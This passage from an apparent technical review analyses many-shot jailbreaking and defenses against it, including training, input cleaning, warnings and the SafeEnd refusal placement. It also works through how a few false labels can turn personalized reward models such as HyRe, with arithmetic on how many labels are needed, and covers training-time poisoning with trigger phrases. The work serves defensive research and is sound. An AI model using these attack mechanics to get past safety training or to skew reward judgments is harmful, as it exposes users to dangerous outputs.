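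With α at 0.3 and the same prior and evidence as before, the model reaches parity after about 72 examples instead of 20. But Bigelow and colleagues added the fading to match power laws that others had measured, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule, so the better fit only partly supports the theory.

The formula doesn't reproduce an exact power law either. According to the formula, doubling the examples from 72 to 144 would still cut resistance by a factor of nearly 4,000. The formula fits the S-shaped rise in the probability of a harmful answer, but it would be risky to use at the extremes, where a developer wants to know whether a rare failure happens one time in a thousand or one in a million.

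The steering experiments are a more distinctive test. If examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior, their effects should add together, so a model steered toward a bad personality should need fewer examples to adopt it. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions about five personalities, including psychopathy and narcissism. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering from strongly against the personality to strongly toward it.

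The effects did add up. On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's answers at steering strengths not used to fit it. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the model adopted the personality, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 across the three models. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama gave similar results, although it adopted the personalities after only a few examples.

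These correlations are impressive, but they don't show that the formula can forecast the effect of longer prompts, because the researchers left only some steering strengths out of the fitting and included the full range of examples. Very strong steering broke the pattern and made the answers random, and a smaller Microsoft model barely responded to steering. The main experiments used one-word answers, so it is unclear how well the formula would describe a detailed answer to a harmful request.

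The Bayesian account also does not easily explain the finding by Kim, Lee and colleagues that long prompts full of harmless text can weaken refusals. A safe assistant and a harmful one would answer most harmless questions similarly, so the likelihood ratio should be close to 1 and the odds should hardly change. Something other than evidence about the assistant must contribute to the effect.

### Induction heads

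A rival account, given in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), attributes much of in-context learning to internal parts of the model called induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. An induction head is a type of attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens when the model processes a new one.

An induction head works with a second head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. When the model reaches a token such as "Harry", the induction head finds earlier tokens whose record contains "Harry" and makes them more probable as the next token. If "Potter" followed "Harry" before, the model favors "Potter" again. In many-shot jailbreaking, the same process would match a harmful question with earlier harmful questions and favor the kind of compliant answer that followed them, without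 the model needing any hypothesis about its assistant.

This requires the heads to match kinds of text as well as exact words. The 2022 paper argues that they do this in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test, which used artificial sequences and didn't involve refusals. Switching off all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so larger models may have other ways to learn from a prompt.

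Anil and colleagues show how this kind of mechanism could produce a power law. In their simplified model, one attention head averages the information from all *n* examples, and later layers use the average to answer the final question. Random differences between examples cancel out as *n* grows. The remaining effect on the attack's success rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1.

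This explains the slow change more naturally than an added fading term does, but it predicts that every exponent is 1, and measured exponents vary with model size. Arora and colleagues object that the simplified model's curve doesn't level off when there are very few examples, whereas real curves do. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, adds that the induction-head account leaves out the network's other main type of layer, which processes each token separately.

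Both accounts could be partly right, since induction heads might be how a model carries out something close to Bayesian updating. The difference still matters to anyone who accepts examples from outside. Suppose three-quarters of the examples show compliance and the rest show refusal, all equally strong. If the model adds up the evidence, 200 examples are far more dangerous than 20, because the surplus of compliant examples grows from 10 to 100. If it averages the evidence, the proportion matters more than the number, so 200 examples have nearly the same effect as 20. Researchers could test which is happening by varying the number and the proportion separately.

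### Four quantities a defender can change

The Bayesian formula is imperfect, but it separates four things a defender can change: the prior, the evidence per example, the number of examples admitted and the hypotheses available. The table applies each change to the earlier case, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 and a likelihood ratio of 2.

| Change | Parity with constant evidence | Parity with fading evidence (α = 0.3) |
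|---|---|---|
| None | 20 examples | 72 examples |
| Make the prior odds 1,000 times lower | 30 examples | 128 examples |
| Halve the log evidence per example | 40 examples | 193 examples |
| Admit at most 10 examples | Not reached (harmful hypothesis at 0.1%) | Not reached (0.003%) |
| Remove the harmful hypothesis | Never | Never |

Ordinary safety training mainly lowers the prior, and steering can lower it further while the model runs. Reducing how much evidence the model takes from each example has a larger effect in this case, but it also makes the model learn more slowly from an honest supplier, unless the developer can weaken only the harmful examples.

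A limit on the number of examples works only if each one is weak. If the likelihood ratio were 10 instead of 2, six examples would reach parity, and a limit of ten would not help. An operator therefore has to know roughly how strong an example can be before choosing a limit.

Examples can teach a system only what its available hypotheses allow. For instance, adding more of the discrimination examples in the 2024 experiments would not have favored the hypothesis of an assistant that answers everything, because the examples fit a narrower hypothesis equally well. Amazon's denied-topic form, which does not accept examples of phrases to allow, restricts the hypotheses by design. A reward model that can only blend its existing heads is similarly restricted, although one of those heads may be too permissive. These restrictions hold however many examples an attacker supplies, but they also prevent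 an honest operator from making any adjustment that the developer left out.

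## Which defenses against long runs of harmful examples work?

Developers have tried to stop many-shot jailbreaking by training the model further and by altering the prompt before the model reads it. Training can raise the intercept of the attack's power law (the model's starting resistance) or lower its exponent (how fast examples erode that resistance). Developers could also limit prompt length, but Anil and colleagues consider this undesirable because it makes a model less useful.

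### Training that raises the starting resistance

Anil and colleagues first measured models' resistance to the attack at several points in each of the two stages of ordinary safety training. In supervised training, a model imitates good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a preference model scores them. Training raised the intercept but did not lower the exponent, so a long enough prompt would still work.

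Reinforcement learning can also change how widely a model spreads its probabilities, which could by itself raise the measured resistance. The team tested this by adjusting the spread directly and found that it explained only a small part of the rise.

They then trained models on the attack itself. For the supervised version, they built prompts with one to ten examples, combining harmless and harmful questions and answers in every possible way. They trained the model to imitate a harmless final answer whatever the prompt contained, then tested it on prompts with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose, but the exponent hardly changed even after about a billion tokens of this training.

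The reinforcement learning version used a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with attacks of up to ten examples. The preference model penalized the harmful answer whenever an attack worked. Again, only the intercept rose. The law's floor, K, also changed little in all of these experiments.

Anil and colleagues conclude that none of this training gives lasting protection, though they leave open whether a different kind of training could.

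### Training that flattens the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that training can change the exponent after all. They tested two methods, separately and together, on Llama 3.1 8B. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study.

The first method is to clean the input. In a chat model's input, special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can strip these markers from anything a user submits, so an invented conversation no longer has the format of a real one. Ackerman and Panickssery assumed attackers would respond by making up their own speaker labels, so they tested cleaning by running the attack with random labels.

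The other method is to fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further, on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks in which an assistant insulted users or answered harmful questions 8 to 65 times, followed by a proper final response. Half of the attacks used the real markers and half used invented labels. The examples also included ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, to preserve the model's ability to learn from a prompt.

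The table shows how often the model responded inappropriately to attacks with up to 48 examples, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test set | No added defense | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as the training data | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
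| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Using GPT-4 Turbo as a second judge gave mostly similar results, except that the rate of insults after cleaning was 54%. Fine-tuning alone worked almost as well as fine-tuning combined with cleaning, which matters for open models because anyone can run them without cleaning the input.

Ackerman and Panickssery also fitted a line to the logarithm of the model's resistance as the number of examples grew. A slope of zero means extra examples no longer help the attacker. On insults, the slope was −0.013 both without a defense and with cleaning alone, and fine-tuning brought it to about zero. On harmful questions from the second and third sources, fine-tuning made the slope slightly positive. But on questions from the same source as the training data, it was still −0.011 after fine-tuning, half as steep as with cleaning alone.

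Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the invented labels in their training data. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. They also suspect that cleaning worked so well partly because such a small model had trouble following the invented labels. Claude 2.0 worked out unfamiliar labels within a few exchanges, so cleaning would probably protect a leading model less.

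Prompt length may explain more of the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as the ones they tested, while Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as those in training. Training may protect a model against attacks of the lengths it was trained on but not against longer ones.

Ackerman and Panickssery expect the fine-tuned model to start failing at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, on questions from the same source as the training data. They treat a prompt of that length as impossible because they give the model's limit as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could use a prompt of the projected length. The experiment therefore shows that training can flatten the curve over the range tested, but doesn't show that it stays flat with more examples.

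Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its training against many-shot attacks neutralized them even with 256 examples. Yet the Llama 3.1 model that Ackerman and Panickssery started from gave inappropriate responses to 44% of one set of harmful questions after 48 examples, and insulted users almost every time. Both reports can be correct if the two teams used different attacks, in which case a developer's success on its own test set is weak evidence about attacks that someone else writes.

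The method may also need more training data on larger models, because the prior shifted more slowly in the larger models that Arora and colleagues trained.

### Adding text to the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tested two defenses that change only the prompt. They ran both on Claude 2.0 with 256 harmful questions and attacks of up to 205 examples.

One defense placed 20 examples of refusals before the attack. This reduced the success rate of an attack with 205 harmful examples only from 61% to 54%. This fits the idea that examples act as evidence, since 20 refusals can't offset 205 compliant answers of similar strength. An operator would have to add more refusals as attacks grew longer, which Anil and colleagues consider impractical.

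The other defense used a written warning, with a paragraph before the attack to tell the model that the coming question might be a trick and that it could refuse, and a sentence after the question to remind it to follow its principles. This cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and it worked about as well on shorter attacks. Unlike the refusals, the warning was an instruction rather than a set of examples, and part of it came after the question. Anil and colleagues didn't test the two parts separately, so the final sentence may account for most of the effect.

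*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) gives evidence that the position of a refusal example affects how well it works as a defense. It introduces SafeEnd, which adds one example after the user's question. The example is a request for help bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal, and it is the same for every user and model. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 32 harmful examples, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defense. The success rate was 58% with the refusal example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end.

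The researchers explain the effect by treating each example in the prompt as a small training step. They recorded the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a fixed harmful question while increasing the number of harmful examples from 1 to 16. The state moved steadily from the region where the models represent harmful requests toward the region for harmless ones. They approximate the shift as:

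ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z ∇Lᵢ

Z is the model's internal state on the question, Lᵢ is its error in predicting the harmful answer in example *i*, N is the number of examples, η is the size of the step, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the model's weights. On this account, a refusal is a step in the opposite direction, and a refusal placed at the end of the prompt takes effect just before the model answers.

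The formula doesn't support the whole explanation. It divides the sum by N, so a hundred similar examples would shift the state no further than ten unless the step size also grew. The sum is also the same in any order, so the formula can't explain why a refusal works so much better at the end than at the start. Models of this type process text from left to right, so a refusal added after a question can't change how the model has represented the question, only the state from which the model starts its answer.

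Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models use the beginning and end of a long prompt better than the middle. That pattern doesn't fit the results either, because the refusal worked worst at the start. The simplest explanation is that the most recent text has an outsized influence. This favors the defender, because an operator can add text after the user's message and the user can't add anything after that.

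The table gives SafeEnd's main results on HarmBench questions, with 32 examples in the many-shot attack. Crescendo is a different attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates over the conversation.

| Model | Many-shot, no defense | Many-shot, SafeEnd | Crescendo, no defense | Crescendo, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0% |
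| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0% |

Without SafeEnd's placement, ten refusal examples reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama only to 55%, close to the 2024 result on Claude 2.0. Two methods that retrain the model on harmful conversations reduced the rate to 25% and 28%.

SafeEnd also remained effective as attacks grew from 32 to 256 examples. The attack success rate stayed at about 4% or less on the two small open models, and at 2.5% or less on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The undefended figures are less reliable because they conflict. Qwen's rate with 32 examples is 39.5% in the main results but 22% in the test of longer attacks, where it reaches 39.5% only with 256 examples. SafeEnd reduces the rate considerably in either case.

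Newer models have since replaced all six that the researchers tested, and GPT-4o was already outdated when they published in May 2026. The many-shot attack succeeded only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro even without a defense, so most of the evidence for a large effect on this attack comes from two small open models. The researchers counted successful attacks with a guard model, Llama Guard 3, which they acknowledge makes mistakes.

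### Effects on ordinary learning from examples

The main objection to any of these defenses is that it may also weaken useful in-context learning, which seems to share a mechanism with many-shot jailbreaking.

Some results support the objection. After targeted supervised training in the 2024 study, harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more probable. The model may have lost some ability to learn from a prompt, or training may have already taught it those answers, so that the examples had nothing to add.

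Ackerman and Panickssery's failed experiments are clearer evidence. The researchers tried to help the model distinguish its own words from a user's through activation steering. They varied the steering vectors, the steering strength and the layers steered, but every version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted normal learning from the prompt.

Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model did much better. To measure in-context learning, they showed it up to 64 examples of labeling each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. The prompt gave no instructions, so the model had to infer the rule, and it did as well as the original model. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its score on a general conversation test barely changed (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85).

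The fine-tuned model did worse than the original in long, harmless conversations. Two AI judges comparing responses side by side chose the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The researchers attribute this to style, since the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. They expect more varied training data to fix it.

SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary performance. Across seven tests of mathematics, science, conversation and long documents, no model lost more than 0.7 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the false-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one set of harmless questions and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on one set. One of the retraining methods, which defended less well against the attack, raised Llama's rate on the first set from 9% to 28%. The written warning is even simpler than SafeEnd,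 but Anil and colleagues did not measure its side effects and recommended that others do so.

These results weaken the objection, at least for small models and fairly short prompts. A model can resist harmful examples and still learn a harmless task, even if both depend on some of the same mechanisms. But real use might be harder for the defenses than these tests. The odd-or-even task resembles the number puzzles that Ackerman and Panickssery included in training to protect the model's ability to learn harmless tasks. The SafeEnd paper reports no separate score for learning a new task from many examples.

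More importantly, neither study tested whether an honest operator can still use examples to adjust a safety judgment. A medical service might give a model examples of an assistant answering frank questions about drug doses because the model is too quick to refuse them. A model trained to ignore examples of an assistant answering questions it would normally refuse might ignore these too, just as it would ignore an attack. Adding a refusal after every question could have a similar effect. An operator could test this by measuring how many legitimate examples it takes to correct an unnecessary refusal, with and without the defense. If that number rises as much as the number of harmful examples an attacker needs, the defense has made the model harder for everyone to adjust.

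### Attackers who know about the defense

None of these studies fully tested a defense against attacks designed to defeat it. Ackerman and Panickssery came closest, by assuming that attackers would replace the missing speaker markers. But they did not let an attacker search for especially effective labels or study the fine-tuned model for new weaknesses.

The SafeEnd tests included attacks that adapt to a model's replies, such as Crescendo, and an improved version of the many-shot attack, whose success rate on Llama fell from 68% to 4.5%. These attackers responded to the model's answers but did not plan for the added refusal. The SafeEnd paper leaves more adaptive attackers to future work. The defense is especially exposed to attackers who plan for the refusal because the added text is fixed and public, so they can test prompts against the exact text an operator will use. The 2024 warning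 has the same weakness.

An attacker could also replace the harmful examples with harmless text. Kim and colleagues weakened refusals by combining a malicious instruction with long stretches of such text, and they warn that defenses that look for harmful content may miss these prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery's training covered runs of harmful answers and insults, so it may not help against harmless filler. Adding text at the end of the prompt might help, since that text doesn't depend on what comes before it, but the SafeEnd researchers did not test it against this attack.

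For now, an operator's easiest option is to add a warning or a refusal after the user's message. SafeEnd adds about 0.05 seconds to a response on Llama 3.1 8B and doesn't need access to the model's weights. But the 2% and 4% success rates come from attackers who didn't account for the added text, and attackers who did would probably succeed more often.

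## Can a few false labels turn a personalized reward model?

The defenses against many-shot jailbreaking try to make a model learn less from examples, whereas a personalized reward model is meant to learn someone's preferences from as few examples as possible. This saves users from labeling many pairs of responses, but it may also let a dishonest supplier skew the model with only a few false labels.

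### How Hypothesis Reweighting works

Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe), a method from Lee and colleagues, adjusts a reward model by changing how much each of its heads counts. The developer first attaches 100 small heads to a finished reward model and trains them all on the same preference pairs. Each head's output includes a fixed random component, so each head has to learn a different correction to fit the data. The heads tend to agree on pairs like those in training but can disagree on others. The 100 heads together add only 0.03% to the size of a two-billion-parameter model.

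Adaptation then takes four steps:

1. The supplier labels a few pairs of responses by marking the better one in each.
2. Every head scores both responses in each pair. The loss of head *k*, written L_k, is the number of pairs in which it prefers the wrong response.
3. The system gives head *k* a weight w_k proportional to exp(−L_k), and scales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. The score of any new response is the weighted average of the heads' scores.

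Each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to a head that made no mistake. If there were only two heads, one with no mistakes and one with two, their weights would be 88% and 12%. This is a version of the Bayesian log-odds rule in which each mistake counts as one unit of evidence.

### Gains from honest examples

Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on RewardBench, a suite of preference datasets covering chat, safety and reasoning. They adapted the model to each dataset separately, so "five examples" means five per dataset. The table shows how often two of the models preferred the right response.

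| Version | 2B model, overall | 2B model, safety | 8B model, overall | 8B model, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.4% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 92.7% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 87.4% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| HyRe, 1 example | 86.5% | 85.1% | 94.3% | 93.0% |
| HyRe, 5 examples | 88.5% | 90.3% | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| HyRe, 10 examples | 89.7% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

These gains are small on safety. Adding the heads lowered the 2B model's safety score by almost five points, and ten examples did little more than reverse that drop. A single honestly labeled example made its safety judgments slightly worse. An older 2B model gained more from ten examples, rising from 84.5% to 90.0%.

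HyRe also did better than few-shot prompting, in which a language model reads the labeled examples in its prompt. On a dataset of requests that a model should not answer, HyRe's accuracy on an 8B Llama model rose from 58.6% with no examples to 71.3% with ten. Prompting raised accuracy from 46.6% to 63.4% for a Llama model of the same size and from 44.4% to 64.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Prompting was also erratic on a second dataset, about refusals, where the Llama model scored 82.4% with one example and 44.4% with twenty.

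HyRe was more accurate in these tests, but the examples changed the prompted models' accuracy more. An attacker cares about how far examples can move a judgment, so HyRe's vulnerability depends on how its weights respond to false labels. Its higher accuracy doesn't make it easier to attack than a prompted model.

### How many false labels an attacker needs

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Lee and colleagues. Suppose that 95 of the 100 heads are strict and always prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, while the other 5 are permissive and always prefer the harmful answer. An attacker submits pairs in which the harmful answer carries the label "better." Each false label counts as a mistake for every strict head and for none of the permissive ones. After *n* such labels, the permissive heads' share of the weight is:

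5 / (5 + 95e^(−n))

| False labels | Weight held by the 5 permissive heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 89% |

Three false labels give the permissive heads more than half of the weight, and five give them nearly all of it. Because the final score is a weighted average, the number of labels needed to change the verdict also depends on the size of the heads' scores. If the strict heads score the refusal two points higher and the permissive heads score the harmful answer one point higher, the permissive heads need more than two-thirds of the weight, which takes four labels.

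Making permissive heads rarer adds little protection. Five false labels give a permissive head 60% of the weight if it is one of 100 heads, and seven give it 52% if it is one of 1,000. The number of false labels needed grows with the logarithm of the ratio of strict to permissive heads, for the same reason that a many-shot attack needs only a few more examples when the prior is lower.

Honest labels help only when they distinguish strict heads from permissive ones. If the attacker's three false labels come with three honest ones about harmful requests, the honest labels cancel the false ones and the permissive heads return to 5%. If the honest examples are instead seven pairs about writing style, on which strict and permissive heads make the same number of mistakes, the three false labels still give the permissive heads 51%, although 70% of the labels are honest.

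An attacker may not need false labels. Suppose the strict heads also favor refusing some harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. A correct label on a pair of responses to such a question counts against a strict head as much as a false label would, so several correct labels would shift the weight to the permissive heads. An honest user who wants fewer unnecessary refusals would submit the same examples, and the formula cannot distinguish that user from an attacker.

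The same arithmetic can also make the reward model too strict. If a few heads score a refusal above every answer about a certain medicine, a handful of labels favoring those refusals would give those heads most of the weight.

Real heads don't divide this neatly. Some false labels would also count against permissive heads, and some strict heads would agree with them, so the change would probably be slower. But the paper's ensemble did contain some very bad heads. On one dataset about refusing offensive requests, the best head chose correctly in every pair and the worst in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. On dangerous requests the gap was 93 points. These figures don't show how many heads were that bad, or whether the same head was permissive on every topic.

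A version of HyRe that chooses its own questions can ask the supplier to label the pairs on which the heads disagree most, because those answers are the most informative. False labels on these pairs also move the weights most, so this version is probably more vulnerable to them. But the supplier can no longer choose the pairs, which makes it harder to submit a one-sided set, such as one consisting only of over-refusals.

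### The effect of one bad label

HyRe limits the effect of a single label by counting mistakes regardless of their size, so one pair can add at most 1 to the loss. Developers more often use cross-entropy, which grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

In the 95/5 example, suppose each strict head prefers the refusal by ten points and each permissive head prefers the harmful answer by ten. Under cross-entropy, one false label would add about 10 to each strict head's loss and almost nothing to each permissive head's loss. The strict heads' weights would fall by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the permissive heads' weights, leaving the permissive heads with 99.9% of the total. The heads that most strongly preferred the correct answer would lose the most weight. With HyRe's loss, the same label would give the permissive heads 13% of the total.

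Lee and colleagues compared the two losses on honest data from three datasets. With ten examples, counting mistakes gave 71.3%, 90.3% and 95.2% accuracy, compared with 62.3%, 87.5% and 93.2% for cross-entropy. They attribute the difference to cross-entropy's sensitivity to outliers, which made it settle on individual heads too quickly. Counting mistakes was both safer and more accurate here, but the bound applies to each label separately, so it doesn't stop an attacker who can supply five false labels.

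The temperature, τ, controls how quickly the weights move by making them proportional to exp(−L_k/τ). HyRe's default is τ = 1. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the heads with the fewest mistakes, while a high one keeps the weights nearly equal.

In the 95/5 example, the permissive heads need a majority of the weight, which takes one false label at τ = 0.1, three at τ = 1 and fifteen at τ = 5. Raising τ seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. Across ten RewardBench datasets, the model averaged about 92.4% before adaptation. With ten examples, it reached 93.4% at τ = 1 and 93.0% at τ = 5. An operator who raised τ from 1 to 5 would therefore lose a little under half of the benefit of adaptation, while an attacker would need five times as many false labels.

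This tradeoff is better than it might appear, because honest examples usually agree with many of the heads already, while an attacker has to overcome a large majority. However, a user with unusual but legitimate preferences also has to overcome that majority, and would need five times as many labels too.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The paper's most relevant safety experiment used two sets of human preferences from Anthropic, one where people chose the more helpful response and one where they chose the more harmless response. Lee and colleagues adapted a model to each set and measured its accuracy on both.

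| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe, adapted to helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe, adapted to harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

A reward model fine-tuned on helpfulness scored the more harmful response higher in about two-thirds of the harmlessness pairs. Adapting HyRe to the same goal left harmlessness accuracy almost unchanged. Restricting the adjustment to blends of existing heads seems to have prevented most of the damage, though it also limited the improvement in helpfulness.

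The result is less reassuring than it looks. Random guessing would score 50%, so the unadapted ensemble could barely recognize harmlessness in these pairs and had little accuracy to lose. The labels were also honest. People who prefer a helpful answer don't usually prefer it because it is harmful, whereas an attacker would reverse the labels on the harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues did not run that worst-case test.

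They did test mixed data, which they describe as evidence of robustness to noisy or mixed signals. They combined examples from a mathematics dataset with examples from a dataset of harmless questions that a model should answer. Accuracy on mathematics was 72.6% when all the examples came from the second dataset, 98.9% when a tenth came from the mathematics dataset, and 99.7% when all of them did. Replacing a tenth of the examples therefore produced 97% of the gain from replacing all of them.

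All the labels in this test were correct, so the test shows that HyRe can learn from a small minority of relevant examples, but not that it can ignore mislabeled ones. An attacker who controls a tenth of the examples might therefore control the judgment on one subject, if the other nine-tenths are about something else.

### Poisoning tests on similar systems

No published work appears to test HyRe, or the similar methods LoRe and PReF, against deliberately false labels. The formulas for LoRe and PReF do suggest how those two methods would respond.

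*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also builds a personal reward from a weighted average of shared scoring functions. On a dataset of real users who supplied fewer than four examples each on average, it predicted new users' preferences with 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for a reward model shared by everyone. But it finds the weights differently, by choosing the nonnegative weights, adding up to 1, that best fit the user's labels under a logistic loss, which is unbounded.

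Suppose three scoring functions rate a harmful response 4 points below a refusal, 1 point below it and 2 points above it. If a user's only label prefers the harmful response, the best fit to that label puts all the weight on the third function. HyRe starts from equal weights and moves away from them gradually, whereas LoRe's formula includes no starting point. Further honest labels would pull the weights back, and software that stops the calculation early might not shift all the weight, but LoRe's formula does not limit the effect of a false label when it is the only one.

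PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), allows the weights on its reward functions to be negative. This is useful for style, because a user who dislikes formal writing can give formality a negative weight. But if one of the functions measured caution, enough false labels could make its weight negative, and the model would then reward recklessness even if none of its original functions did. HyRe and LoRe can't reverse a function this way.

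PReF adds a penalty on large weights, which limits how strongly a few answers can affect the score. But the penalty pulls the weights toward zero, and if the weight on caution is zero, caution has no effect on the score. A penalty that pulled the weights toward the developer's standard would protect that standard better.

So far, these risks are theoretical. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the functions their system learned, and the descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness." With functions like these, someone who supplied false labels could make the system write badly but could hardly make it dangerous. In their study, 28 volunteers each labeled 15 pairs for the system to learn from, and they preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time.

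Two other methods have been tested with false labels. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a system that compresses a user's labeled pairs into a short list of numbers representing their preferences, then uses that list to score responses. After training, the researchers reversed some of the labels. With 25% reversed, the system still predicted preferences better than methods that don't personalize. With 50% reversed, the labels carried no information, and the system did about as well as an ordinary reward model.

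This shows resistance to careless users more than to dishonest ones. Random errors partly cancel out, and they do the most damage when half the labels are wrong, because that leaves no pattern to learn. An attacker would reverse every label, which gives the system a consistent pattern in the wrong direction. The simulated users in the main language-model tests also differed over qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so the results are weak evidence about requests for dangerous help.

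The closest to a direct test is an experiment by Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), who wanted their model to follow reversed labels. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, they trained a reward model to read labeled pairs in its prompt and apply the implied preference to new pairs. They then reversed the labels so that the examples favored harmful or dishonest responses. With up to 64 examples, the model followed the reversed preference on as many as 89% of new pairs.

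Hong and colleagues present this result as a success because conventional reward models could not adapt to the reversed standard. It is also the strongest evidence that false labels can turn a personalized reward model. The model has only three or four billion parameters, depending on the version, but a larger version would probably behave the same way, because the researchers designed the model to follow whatever preference the examples show.

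They also varied the proportion of reversed labels from none to all. The examples came from a safety dataset, and the test questions were moral dilemmas. On average, the share of judgments that followed the reversed preference differed from the share of reversed labels by about 10 percentage points with 8 examples and 8 percentage points with 64 examples. False safety labels therefore affected judgments on a different kind of question.

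The model from Hong and colleagues gives some influence to every false label. HyRe mostly ignores a minority of false labels, as long as the honest ones concern the same kind of case, but it changes abruptly when false labels become the majority. If two of eight relevant labels were false, the model from Hong and colleagues would make roughly a quarter of its judgments by the false standard, give or take ten points. In the 95/5 example, the same labels would reduce HyRe's permissive heads to 0.1% of the weight, because the honest labels outnumber the false ones by four. With six false labels out of eight, the permissive heads would hold 74%. HyRe therefore seems better suited to examples from several suppliers, but neither method protects a system that gets all its examples from one person.

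Another of their experiments supports the concern about one-sided examples with correct labels. They mixed examples where the model should answer with examples where it should refuse, and varied the proportions. As the share of "should answer" examples grew, the model got better at recognizing when to answer and worse at recognizing when to refuse. One version, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, could still do well on both with some mixtures, so the tradeoff depends partly on the underlying model.

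Even with honestly labeled examples, this model did not beat a conventional reward model on RewardBench's safety questions. It scored 85.6% with one example and 95.4% with 64, while the conventional model scored 96.0% with none. With one example, its score varied widely depending on which example was used. An operator who wants only a standard safety judgment would therefore take on the risk of false labels without gaining accuracy.

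### Comparison with poisoning in training

False labels can also damage models during ordinary training, but this usually takes many more of them. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, reversed some of the labels in a set of 42,537 preference pairs and trained language models on the result. They also added a trigger phrase to the affected prompts, so that the model would misbehave when the phrase appeared. With a method that trains the language model directly on preference pairs, poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, was enough. Earlier work on a method that first trains a reward model had needed at least 4%.

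The researchers could use so few pairs only because they chose the ones that would influence training most. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, a Llama 2 model scored 3.4 after training with 0.5% of pairs chosen this way and 2.3 with the same number chosen at random. This is another reason to doubt that tests with random errors show how well a personalized model would withstand an attacker.

Reward models are vulnerable in training too. *SAFER* (2025) reversed 0.5% to 5% of a reward model's training labels, choosing pairs that involved safety. The model became worse at judging safety, but its judgments of ordinary chat stayed about the same at some of these levels. A developer who checked only chat quality could miss the damage.

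Three false labels out of five and 212 out of 42,537 pose different threats, though, because retraining on the larger set affects every user and is harder to undo than a change to one user's head weights. The difference disappears if a provider trains its shared model on personal feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that one user can write prompts and vote on responses to make a model trained on such feedback state false facts or write insecure code for other users.

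### From a turned reward model to harmful output

A reward model only scores responses, so turning it doesn't necessarily produce harmful text. If it selects from a chatbot's candidate answers and all of them are refusals, the output is still a refusal. Suppose the chatbot complies with a harmful request once in 100 attempts, and the system generates 16 candidates. The chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. A turned reward model would select that candidate, which a strict one would almost always reject. The same false labels would do far more damage if a developer used the turned scores to train the chatbot, because training would make the harmful answers more common.

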